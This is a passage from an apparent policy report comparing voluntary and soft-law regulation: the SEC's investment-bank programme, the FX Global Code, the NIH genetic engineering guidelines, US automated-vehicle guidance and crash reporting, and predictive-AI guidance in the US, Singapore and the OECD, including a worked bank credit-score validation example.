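GAO had also pointed out in 1996 that nothing had changed for the insurers' derivatives affiliates, which the framework didn't cover. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group, whose derivatives affiliate had sold large amounts of credit default swaps. The underlying losses came from mortgages, so blaming the crisis on the exemption would go too far. But regulators had little information about who owed what to whom, the subject of the CFTC's earlier questions about reporting.

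### The SEC's bargain with the investment banks

Four of the six firms from 1995 (Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) later joined a second voluntary arrangement, along with Bear Stearns. The SEC could regulate their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but not the parent companies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made SEC supervision optional for investment bank holding companies. In 2004 the SEC amended its rules to give the firms an incentive to accept supervision of their parent companies.

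The agency's inspector general set out the terms in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). A firm's broker-dealer could stop using the standard formula for net capital, the liquid resources it must keep to meet claims, and rely on mathematical models instead. In return, the parent company accepted supervision of the whole group. It had to:

- keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, under the international Basel standards
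- hold enough liquid assets to last a year without new unsecured borrowing
- maintain a system of internal risk controls
- report regularly to the SEC and open its books to inspectors.

The programme was not fully voluntary, because European Union law threatened to restrict the European operations of any American firm whose group as a whole had no supervisor at home. The inspector general gave this threat and the favourable capital treatment as the two reasons the firms agreed to it.

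Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 while complying with the programme's main requirements. By its own figures, which the inspector general didn't check, it had more capital than it needed even in its last week. Its liquid funds had risen from $7.6 billion the previous May to up to $21 billion early that month. It ran short within days because lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. The programme had allowed for a year without unsecured loans but had assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral, though perhaps on worse terms. The SEC pointed out that no regulatory model for banks had considered the loss of secured loans either.

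The inspector general also found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, had high leverage, and had too few people managing its mortgage risk, who at times lacked expertise. The SEC staff didn't make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage. Albert Kyle, a finance professor hired by the inspector general, concluded that they acted as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the Basel ratio stayed above 10%. The SEC had approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. About 25 people ran the programme. The inspector general said the audit could not show that any of these failings caused the collapse.

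### Did the 2004 change raise leverage?

A common account of the crisis is that the SEC abolished a limit on borrowing in 2004 and the investment banks then doubled their leverage. The inspector general's figures seem to support this. Under the old rules, a broker-dealer could keep its debt below 15 times its net capital. The new programme had no leverage limit, and by 2008 Bear Stearns had assets about 33 times its capital. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that ran the programme, blamed the losses on inadequate net capital and the lack of constraints on debt.

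The two ratios measure different things, however. The limit of 15 applied to a broker-dealer subsidiary, while the figure of 33 describes the parent company and everything it owned. The inspector general noted that the limit was also optional. A broker-dealer could instead hold net capital equal to 2% of certain amounts its customers owed. Erik Sirri, who directed the same SEC division in 2008, said in a 2009 speech that the large firms had long used this second method, so the 2004 change had not removed any leverage limit that bound them.

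GAO also compared four of the five firms in a 2009 report and found that three had leverage of at least 28 to 1 at the end of 1998, higher than at the end of 2006. The strong version of the claim is therefore probably wrong. The weaker version is better supported, because using the models gave firms more favourable capital treatment and the SEC monitored leverage at Bear Stearns without limiting it. It is unclear how much those choices added to the firms' borrowing.

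SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", and that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's mandate. By then Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve, which left the programme with no firms to supervise.

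Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A firm that can leave is harder to press, and in July he had asked Congress for mandatory powers. But Bear Stearns stayed in the programme and met its capital and liquidity requirements. A compulsory programme with the same requirements and equally hesitant staff would probably have failed too.

### A currency code with a review date

The FX Global Code sets out principles of good practice for foreign exchange, the trading of currencies, but it isn't law. Central banks and private firms wrote it after regulators fined several large banks billions of dollars because their traders had manipulated exchange rate benchmarks. They published it in May 2017, and the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), an international group of central banks and market participants, maintains it.

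A firm adheres to the code by signing a statement of commitment, which usually appears on a public register. The Bank of England signed again in June 2025, attesting that its internal processes were consistent with the revised code, as Mondo Visione's *Bank Of England Renews Its Commitment* (2025) reports. It had earlier encouraged its regular counterparties to sign, according to FF News' *Bank of England renews its commitment*, and banks have a reason to listen to a central bank they trade with.

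In December 2017, seven months after the code was published, the committee changed its guidance on "last look", a dealer's final chance to reject a customer's order at a quoted price. It made fuller revisions in July 2021 and December 2024. The next three-yearly review is due in 2027, and the committee launched a survey in August 2026 to help set its scope (Lambert, 2026, *GFXC Officially Launches Latest FX Global Code Survey*).

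The evidence on adherence is mixed. The number of statements rose from just over 100 in April 2018 to 1,388 in December 2025 and 1,549 in June 2026. According to GFXC's *Minutes* (2026), 120 of the 161 statements added since December came from including Indonesia's register in the index, and only 18 were new entries in 2026. The committee didn't explain the other 23. Its chairman acknowledged that growth had slowed, and a working group was drafting a letter to large investors that still hadn't signed.

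Signing may also change little, since firms attest to their own processes and the register records their promises rather than any inspections. The total number of signatories doesn't show how many have committed to the latest version of the code, and in July 2025 the committee had to remind signatories to renew (GFXC, 2025). The committee also publishes disclosure sheets on which dealers and trading platforms can describe how they handle orders, but few use them. One of the committee's working groups attributed this partly to the sheets being voluntary and separate from the code.

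### Why the currency code stayed current

The clearest difference is the review date. The firms in the Derivatives Policy Group called their framework part of a process and expected to refine it, but they didn't commit to a date. When the CFTC tried to reopen the question of derivatives, its opponents could argue that even asking was harmful. Nobody has to win that argument in the currency market, because the committee reopens its code every three years whether or not anyone is worried. A fixed date reduces the advantage that Capoccia saw in controlling when reform is discussed.

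Public commitments probably help too. The derivatives dealers reported confidentially to two agencies, so customers and competitors couldn't see the reports. Anyone can look up which firms have signed the currency code, and a central bank can ask a counterparty why it hasn't signed. But public commitment can't have been decisive, because anyone could also find out which investment banks had joined the SEC's programme.

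The currency code may have succeeded partly because it is less demanding. It covers conduct, such as how a dealer handles a customer's order, and doesn't require firms to hold more capital or borrow less. Stricter rules for derivatives dealers and investment banks would have cost them a lot of money, which gave them more reason to resist. The currency code is also backed by hard law, since regulators had already shown that they would punish manipulation. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

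The currency code is also weaker than the SEC's programme in one respect. SEC staff could enter a firm and read its books, even if they made poor use of what they found, and the code has no equivalent. Its committee has dealt with outdated text but not with checking whether firms comply.

AI will test whether the review works when the market changes quickly. A GFXC technology working group, with 25 contributors from 19 organisations, is considering whether AI and digital assets call for changes to the code in 2027. The group has observed that people are moving from making trades to overseeing the systems that make them. At the June 2026 meeting, one panellist preferred broad principles because detailed guidance for firms could quickly go out of date. The committee will have to consider the question in 2027, but it may decide to change nothing.

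## Guidance on genetic engineering and automated vehicles since 1976

The committee that maintains the currency code reviews it every three years but can't punish firms that ignore it. Since the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has had a procedure for revising its genetic engineering guidelines and a penalty for violating them. The federal government issued four versions of its guidance on automated vehicles between 2016 and 2020, but that guidance had no set procedure for revision and no penalty.

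### Rules that biologists asked for

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, which copies it as it multiplies. Bacteria can make human insulin this way. In 1973, researchers at a conference worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might accidentally become able to cause disease, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. The Academy's panel called for a pause on some experiments in 1974, and about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after scientists first raised the problem.

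NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) assigned experiments to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory with open benches to a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use weakened strains that could barely survive outside a laboratory. NIH banned the experiments it considered most dangerous and any deliberate release of modified organisms.

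Scientists were already following the Asilomar recommendations, but ignoring them carried no penalty, and NIH expected that the "currently high level of voluntary compliance would be eroded with time". It therefore made compliance a condition of funding. Other federal agencies that paid for this research did the same, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must now follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. A violation in one laboratory can cause other laboratories at the same university to lose their grants, so the university has a strong reason to police its researchers.

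A local biosafety committee does much of that policing. NIH (2024) requires at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. The committee assesses the risk of an experiment and approves the level of containment, and members can't approve their own projects. The institution chooses the members and benefits from the research, so the committee isn't fully independent. NIH has tried to compensate by requiring institutions, since June 2025, to post the minutes of committee meetings online.

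If the guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, these committees can't let it begin until NIH has set a containment level. In 2026, by contrast, American bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance because the agents were novel, and banks could keep using them in the meantime.

### Loosening and tightening the guidelines

NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering had no procedure for revision. By 1978 NIH had found them unnecessarily restrictive, and that year it added a procedure for changing them. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee debated the change in public, and the director decided whether to adopt it.

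The committee quickly used this procedure to relax the rules. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the strain. In April 1981, the biologists Allen Campbell and David Baltimore had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, had signed the 1974 call for a pause. A working group disagreed with the proposal, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

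These years are good evidence for soft law. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and two got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A 1977 statute might have preserved precautions that scientists soon considered excessive. But rules are easier to loosen than to tighten, because researchers burdened by a precaution will ask for its removal. It is harder to show that the procedure worked as well when a new technique called for tighter rules.

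Guidance on genetic engineering has changed more slowly. NIH (2024) lists 28 amendments that took effect between July 1994 and September 2024. Seventeen came before February 2002, and the next did not take effect until September 2009. The procedure allows NIH to revise the guidelines but sets no deadline for doing so.

NIH's original guidelines covered DNA that researchers made by joining pieces from different organisms, but laboratories later learned to build long stretches of DNA from chemicals. NIH extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA in an amendment that took effect in March 2013. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2012) justified the change on the grounds that containment matters regardless of how someone made the organism.

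The other technique is the gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more offspring than normal inheritance predicts and so can spread through a wild population. In 2015, researchers showed that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could produce one in fruit flies. NIH's rules specific to gene drives took effect nine years later, on 30 September 2024, although the public comment period took only 62 days. NIH's general rules already applied to organisms modified with recombinant DNA, which made the delay less serious. The amendment added precautions, including a minimum containment level and a safety officer.

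### Outside the guidelines

A company or institute that takes no NIH money can still ignore the guidelines. A Senate bill in 1980 would have required such organisations to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress didn't act on it. Johnson reported in 1982, without giving figures, that most of industry had decided to comply voluntarily. Some states and cities passed their own rules. NIH still only encourages organisations it doesn't fund to comply, and this gap in coverage has probably grown with commercial biotechnology.

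The guidelines also omit unmodified natural pathogens, although other federal rules cover the most dangerous ones. On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed to close this gap by replacing the guidelines with a policy on all research with biohazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would keep the funding condition and require institutions to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and to post every incident report online. Unlike the guidelines, the new policy would not cover genetically modified plants (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the 2024 guidelines still apply.

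This would be displacement after almost fifty years of amending one document. Layering continues around that document, however. On 28 July 2026, the White House issued a separate policy restricting two categories of high-risk biological research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

### Four versions of advice on automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets binding safety standards for American vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Its standards mostly assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NHTSA and its parent, the Department of Transportation, turned to guidance for self-driving cars.

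| Version | What it added | What it withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, September 2016 | A safety assessment covering 15 areas, which NHTSA asked companies to submit, and a model policy for states | Nothing |
| *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, September 2017 | A shorter list of 12 safety elements and a voluntary self-assessment | The 2016 policy, including its areas on privacy, ethics, and registration and certification |
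| *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, October 2018 | Trucks, public transport and rail, and a plan to let "driver" in federal rules include an automated system | The official status of ten test sites |
| *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies*, January 2020 | Ten principles for the whole federal government | Nothing |

The 2017 version of the automated vehicle guidance replaced the first, and the next two versions added to it without changing its 12 safety elements. As a result, by 2020 the advice on how to build and test a safe vehicle was more than two years old. NHTSA had also asked states not to write the 2017 guidance into law.

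### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone.

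In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, attributed the crash mainly to the operator's inattention. It listed Uber's poor management of that risk and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

NTSB also criticised the voluntary self-assessments. Only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). NTSB staff said NHTSA had no mechanism for evaluating the reports it received. Board member Jennifer Homendy said NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives".

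The following year, 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had filed reports. Ensar Becic of the NTSB said the guidance gave companies no metrics for judging whether they had met the safety goals. He said some reports were detailed but others were "marketing brochures" (FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*).

NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA require the reports and evaluate the safeguards in them. Requiring the reports would have achieved little alone, since a company can fill a mandatory report with marketing too. But evaluating the safeguards might have helped in Tempe. A reviewer who asked how Uber kept its operators attentive could have found the weakness before the crash, though Uber might not have fixed it.

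NHTSA had an argument for waiting, since automated vehicles might save many lives and early rules could have delayed them or favoured the wrong design. That argument is much stronger against prescribing how a car should drive than against asking companies what had gone wrong.

### Mandatory crash reports

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA began requiring manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance that can steer and control speed together while a human supervises. Before this, NHTSA's timely information about crashes was limited and inconsistent between companies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The agency already had a legal duty to police dangerous defects, but it couldn't easily tell whether these vehicles had them.

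According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies must report a crash if the system was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. This requirement would have covered the Tempe crash.

The order was binding, yet NHTSA wrote and revised it quickly because Congress had already given it the power to demand information. NHTSA replaced the first text on 12 August 2021, six weeks after issuing it, and amended it again in 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version eased some reporting duties but kept the basic structure, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. An agency with existing statutory power can sometimes act as quickly as one that publishes guidance. This qualifies the pacing argument, which usually compares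 soft law with a statute that a legislature has yet to pass.

The order asked only for information, which helped. Standards for driving are taking much longer. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that NHTSA had proposed several rules on automated vehicle technology and finalised one. The agency has planned a rulemaking on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems, which would begin by asking the public what the tests should measure.

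In 2026, NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme under which companies would have accepted more federal oversight, and proposed amending a brake standard that requires a foot pedal, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July its head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. In October, NHTSA proposed specifications for equipment, including cyan lights, on vehicles that only a computer can drive.

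Crash reporting is less secure than it looks. When NHTSA announced that it would turn the order into a permanent rule, the order was due to expire in April 2026. In 2026 the agency was still seeking reinstatement of the federal approval it needs to collect the reports.

### The coverage test at two dates

The table applies the coverage test to an organism escaping from an NIH-funded laboratory and to a self-driving test car hitting a pedestrian.

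| | Laboratory escape, 1976 | Laboratory escape, 2026 | Test car, March 2018 | Test car, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named?** | Yes | Yes, if someone has modified the organism | In part, as a general need to detect objects | Yes, as a crash to report |
| **Someone answerable?** | Yes, the researcher and the institution | Yes, the same | In part, under general vehicle safety law | Yes, for reporting, and under the same general law |
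| **Control?** | Yes, containment levels | Yes, containment levels | In part, safety elements without metrics | In part, with no federal test of driving |
| **Anyone checks?** | Yes, NIH and a local committee | Yes, with incident reports as well | No federal review of safety plans | In part, mostly after a crash |

For a laboratory without NIH money, the guidelines identify the risk and describe a control at both dates, but they hold nobody responsible and don't require anyone to check. The strongest answers in the table therefore depend on who funds the research. NHTSA's powers, by contrast, apply to every manufacturer, but until 2021 the agency didn't use them to find out how automated cars were failing.

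### Revision, leverage and evidence

The biology guidelines covered their main risk better because NIH had a procedure that let people propose a particular change, argue about it in public and get a decision. More frequent revision can't explain the difference, since the Department of Transportation published four documents in less time than the nine years NIH took to write rules for gene drives. The vehicle guidance changed mostly when officials wanted to announce a new approach, and nothing obliged them to answer a complaint such as Becic's about the missing metrics.

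The funding condition probably mattered more than the procedure for revising the guidelines. Without it, NIH could have revised its containment levels just as often, and laboratories could have ignored them. Attaching conditions to grants is convenient because the funder needs no new law, but it works only on people who want the money. Large AI companies mostly don't depend on public grants, so a regulator copying NIH would need something else they want, such as access to government contracts.

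Incident reports help with both problems because they can reveal which advice has failed and which firms to question. But the totals alone can't show which system is safer, because more than one company may report the same crash, as NHTSA warns on its data page, and companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drove. Mandatory reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong. Under its 2026 draft, NIH would try to learn earlier by inviting institutions to report near misses in confidence. NIH promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment.

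## Guidance written for predictive AI, 2011 to 2022

Regulators who rely on incident reports learn slowly which of their advice works, because laboratory escapes and fatal crashes are rare. Banks get evidence faster, because some of their borrowers default every year. American regulators wrote guidance on models that centered on comparing such outcomes with the predictions. Several years later, Singapore's regulators and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote guidance for similar systems that paid more attention to the people the systems assess.

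### What American regulators counted as a model

On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve sent its supervisory staff a letter about the models that banks use, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know as SR 11-7. The detail is in its attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The attachment extended the OCC's 2000 guidance on validating models to cover how banks build, use and govern them.

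The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be opinions as long as the output is a number. For example, a model could use a loan officer's rating of a baker's management skills from 1 to 5, but the officer's written opinion of the baker would not count as a model. In a footnote, the regulators said banks should also rigorously control qualitative methods that fall outside the definition, but they did not explain how.

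The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by objective, informed people who can get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus rises with lending volume has the wrong incentives, and one whose reports the head of lending can ignore has no influence. The regulators didn't expect a model's users to provide enough challenge, because users rarely question a result that benefits them.

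### Validating one credit score

Suppose the bank that received the bakery's application for $20,000 scores small businesses with a simple formula. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

z = −4 + 2 × (debt ÷ annual income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in two years) − 0.05 × (years in business)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The bakery's debt is 60% of its annual income, it has missed one payment, and it has been open for eight years, so z is −4 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −2.4. This gives a probability of default of 8.3%. The bank lends when the probability is below 10%, so it approves the loan.

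The regulators divided validation into three parts. The first, evaluation of **conceptual soundness**, examines the model's design, ideally before anyone uses the model. Validators check whether research supports the choice of variables and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs to see how the output responds. If the bakery's debt rose from 60% to 65% of its income, its estimated probability of default would rise only to 9.1%. A second missed payment would raise it to 16.8%, and the bank would refuse the loan. A validator should ask whether the old loan records support such a large jump, or whether the developers had data on only a few businesses with two missed payments.

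**Ongoing monitoring** continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data still mean the same thing, since a credit bureau might change what it counts as a missed payment. They also compare the model's scores with other estimates, called benchmarks. If a bureau's score put the bakery's risk at 14%, the bank should investigate, although the regulators warned that a benchmark is only another prediction.

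Overrides, where staff depart from the model's output, also provide evidence about the model. Suppose officers approve 40 businesses that the model would have refused, with an average predicted default risk of 15%. The model predicts six defaults, but only one business defaults. That would happen about 1% of the time if the model were right, so the officers probably know something that it leaves out. The regulators treated overrides that consistently outperform a model as a sign that it needs revision.

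**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. Two years later, the bank looks at 1,000 loans that the model approved and that the developers did not use to build it.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% (average 2%) | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| 3% to 6% (average 5%) | 300 | 15 | 16 |
| 6% to 10% (average 8%) | 200 | 16 | 34 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 41 | 61 |

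If the model were right and the defaults were independent, the total would fall between 29 and 53 about 95% of the time. It was 61, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, with default rates rising from 2% to 5% to 17% across the three groups. But the riskiest group, which includes the bakery, defaulted about twice as often as predicted and well above the bank's 10% limit. A bank that tested only the ranking would have missed this error, which is why the regulators wanted several tests.

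The comparison doesn't explain the failure. A recession could have hit many small businesses at once, and then the defaults weren't independent and the expected range was too narrow. The regulators told banks to work out whether such a gap came from a missing factor, another error in the formula or chance. If the bank adjusts the formula, it should test the old and new versions side by side. Because two years is a long time to wait, it should also track early signs of trouble, such as payments missed in the first few months of a loan.

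A bank that finds significant deficiencies during validation should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it fixes them. Banks should also keep an inventory of their models, review each one at least once a year and have internal auditors check that all this happens.

The back-test covers only loans that the bank made, however, so the bank never learns whether the businesses it refused would have repaid. A formula that was too harsh on bakeries would deny loans to bakers who would have repaid them and cost the bank some profit, but it would produce no unexpected defaults. Bank supervisors understandably concentrated on bad loans, because they care mainly about losses that could weaken a bank.

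### Singapore's principles for financial firms

On 12 November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018) describes them as guidance to strengthen how firms govern their use of AI and data analytics.

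PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) lists the 14 principles for firms in full. A shortened version follows.

| Heading | Principles |
|---|---|
| **Fairness** | 1. Avoid systematically disadvantaging people without justification. 2. Justify any use of personal attributes. 3. Regularly review data and models for accuracy, relevance and bias. 4. Regularly review decisions to see that models behave as intended. |
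| **Ethics** | 5. Follow the firm's own ethical standards. 6. Hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same standards as human ones. |
| **Accountability** | 7. Have a suitable internal authority approve the use of AI. 8. Answer for models from suppliers as well as the firm's own. 9. Make managers and the board aware of the use of AI. 10. Let people query decisions and appeal against them. 11. Consider verified new information from them during a review. |
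| **Transparency** | 12. Tell people that the firm uses AI. 13. Explain on request which data the firm used and how they affected the decision. 14. Explain on request what consequences the decision may have. |

Principles 10 to 14 help with a gap in the back-test, which can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A baker refused a loan could ask which data counted against the business, send in newer accounts and get a review. If many such appeals succeeded, the bank would have evidence that its formula was too harsh. But it would hear only from people who appealed, so it still wouldn't know how many good borrowers it had turned away.

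The principles are short, and PwC noted that MAS had not set criteria for when a difference in treatment is "justified" and had given very little guidance on appeals. PwC sells advice on filling such gaps, but its observation is correct. If the bank approves 70 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 55 of every 100 from another, FEAT gives it no criteria for deciding whether the difference is a problem.

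More than three years after the principles were published, MAS (2022) announced an open-source toolkit and five white papers on assessing systems against them, including a checklist. A consortium of 27 industry members wrote the white papers. According to *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025), the toolkit initially covered only fairness, and a 2023 version added the other three headings. Firms could devise their own tests in the meantime, but the FEAT case suggests that the second part of the response lag, between publishing guidance and making it usable, can be much longer than the drafting.

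### How much a person should be involved

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote voluntary guidance for every industry. Its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) grew out of a discussion paper from June 2018. The second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), added examples from companies and advice on making systems robust and auditable. Both editions covered internal governance, human involvement, the management of data and models, and communication with customers.

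The commission described three degrees of human involvement:

- **Human in the loop:** the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses.
- **Human over the loop:** the AI operates while a person supervises and can take over, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- **Human out of the loop:** the AI decides and nobody can override it, as when an online shop recommends products.

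To decide how much to involve people, a company uses a two-by-two matrix of how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. The commission gave the example of an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), a plainer guide, uses a similar example.

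At the bank, wrongly refusing a loan could seriously harm a bakery, and the error is fairly likely if the bakery has a short credit history. These are reasons for an officer to make the decision. The bank would not need an officer to suggest a savings account to the same customer.

The 2020 edition mentions other factors that companies may consider, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Checking each one for ten seconds would occupy over 800 people at any moment. A poor allocation usually does little or no harm, so Grab left people out of the loop. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank used the matrix for a model that looks for money laundering and chose to keep a human over the loop.

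Grab's two reasons supported the same choice, but they can conflict. The commission gave driverless vehicles and high-speed trading as examples of cases where keeping a human in the loop is impractical, and in both a mistake can cause serious harm. For safety-critical systems, it advised letting a person take control or, where that isn't possible, making sure the system can shut down safely.

The framework was also more practical than FEAT in places. One of its examples is pymetrics, a recruitment technology company that tests its models against an American employment standard called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. The rule is crude and concerns hiring, but it sets a clear threshold. The bank's approval rates of 55% and 70% would narrowly fail it, with a ratio of 79%.

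Another suggestion was to explain a decision by telling customers what would have changed it. Suppose the bakery had missed two payments and the bank had refused the loan. With the formula above, a clerk can work out that the bank would have approved the loan if the bakery's debt had been 30% of its annual income instead of 60%. The baker could understand that and perhaps act on it.

### The OECD's principles and how the texts fitted together

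In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's five principles on AI, which cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. They are much more general than the American or Singaporean guidance, and contain nothing like a back-test or a matrix.

The OECD's definition of AI has had more practical influence. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, used a very similar definition in its own voluntary framework. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes that definition.

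These early texts were fairly coherent. PDPC took part in the OECD's expert group and drew on that experience for the second edition of its framework. MAS updated FEAT in early 2019 to reflect PDPC's framework, according to Allen and colleagues. PDPC referred financial firms to FEAT and warned them that following its own framework did not mean they complied with their sector's rules.

All the guidance documents named the risk of an inaccurate or unfair decision, at least in general terms, and said that someone should answer for it. They differed much more on whether anyone checked that firms followed them. Only the American guidance came with examiners, who visited banks and could ask for the validation reports. PDPC offered companies a guide for assessing themselves, and the OECD had no role in checking individual firms.

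Their present status varies too. American regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's new letter, and the OECD has revised its principles. PDPC's 2020 framework remains the base for Singapore's later guidance. The OECD's database entry on FEAT, *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, gives no end date, but MAS has proposed broader guidelines on AI risk, according to *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

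### What the drafters took for granted

The bank's validators could test the credit score because it did one thing and "default" has a definite meaning. The American regulators wanted every model to start with a clear statement of purpose, and PDPC told companies to decide on their objective before choosing how much to involve people. Under the OECD's definition, humans set the objectives. Without a bounded task, it's hard to say what counts as an error.

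The drafters also expected inputs and outputs to be stable. The same facts about the bakery produce 8.3% every time, and an annual review is often enough if customers and markets change slowly. PDPC warned about models that keep learning after a company starts using them, and advised companies to plan for systems with deliberate randomness. Such models and systems were exceptions in 2020, but a language model may word its summary of the bakery's accounts differently each time.

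Another assumption was that a person would act on the output. This is clearest in the American guidance, which discusses staff who override models and reports to decision makers. PDPC accepted that some systems could run with nobody in the loop, but its examples were narrow. Grab's model allocates trips, and the shop's system recommends food. Neither could do anything else on its own, so a company could estimate the harm from a mistake in advance.

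Finally, the drafters assumed that a company could inspect the system it used. The American regulators recognised that suppliers often keep their code secret, and told banks to get test results from them, rely more on benchmarks and sensitivity analysis, and plan for losing the supplier. PDPC suggested that companies might need details from suppliers such as a commercial model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. That is reasonable for the bank's formula, which has four weights. But the companies behind the strongest language models keep the weights secret, and a bank that had all of them still couldn't use them to work out why a summary contained a false turnover figure.

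PDPC described its framework as independent of any particular algorithm or technology. The minister's foreword to the 2020 edition mentioned GPT-2, an early language model, and warned that its text was hard to tell from human writing. But the framework's examples of AI output were predictions, recommendations and classifications. The drafters had anticipated text generators, but few companies were using them, so the drafters had little practice to base guidance on. Allen and colleagues argue that Singapore's later decision to write a separate framework for generative AI somewhat undermines the claim that the original was general.

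PDPC also excluded companies that were only updating off-the-shelf software that now included AI. This spared small firms from drawing up a governance plan for a spam filter. The exclusion became a larger omission once suppliers started adding AI assistants to ordinary office software, because a company could then acquire a powerful system through a routine update.

### Does "out of the loop" describe autonomy?

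Osmond and Jego criticise the 2020 framework for treating autonomy merely as having a human out of the loop. In their view, a system is autonomous because of how it is built, with software that calls a model repeatedly, runs the tools the model selects and feeds back the results. Developers control this through instructions, access permissions and limits on what the software can reach, and Osmond and Jego think regulators should concentrate on those controls. They object to PDPC's statement that such a system has "full control" because it directs attention to the model's behaviour instead of the developer's choices.

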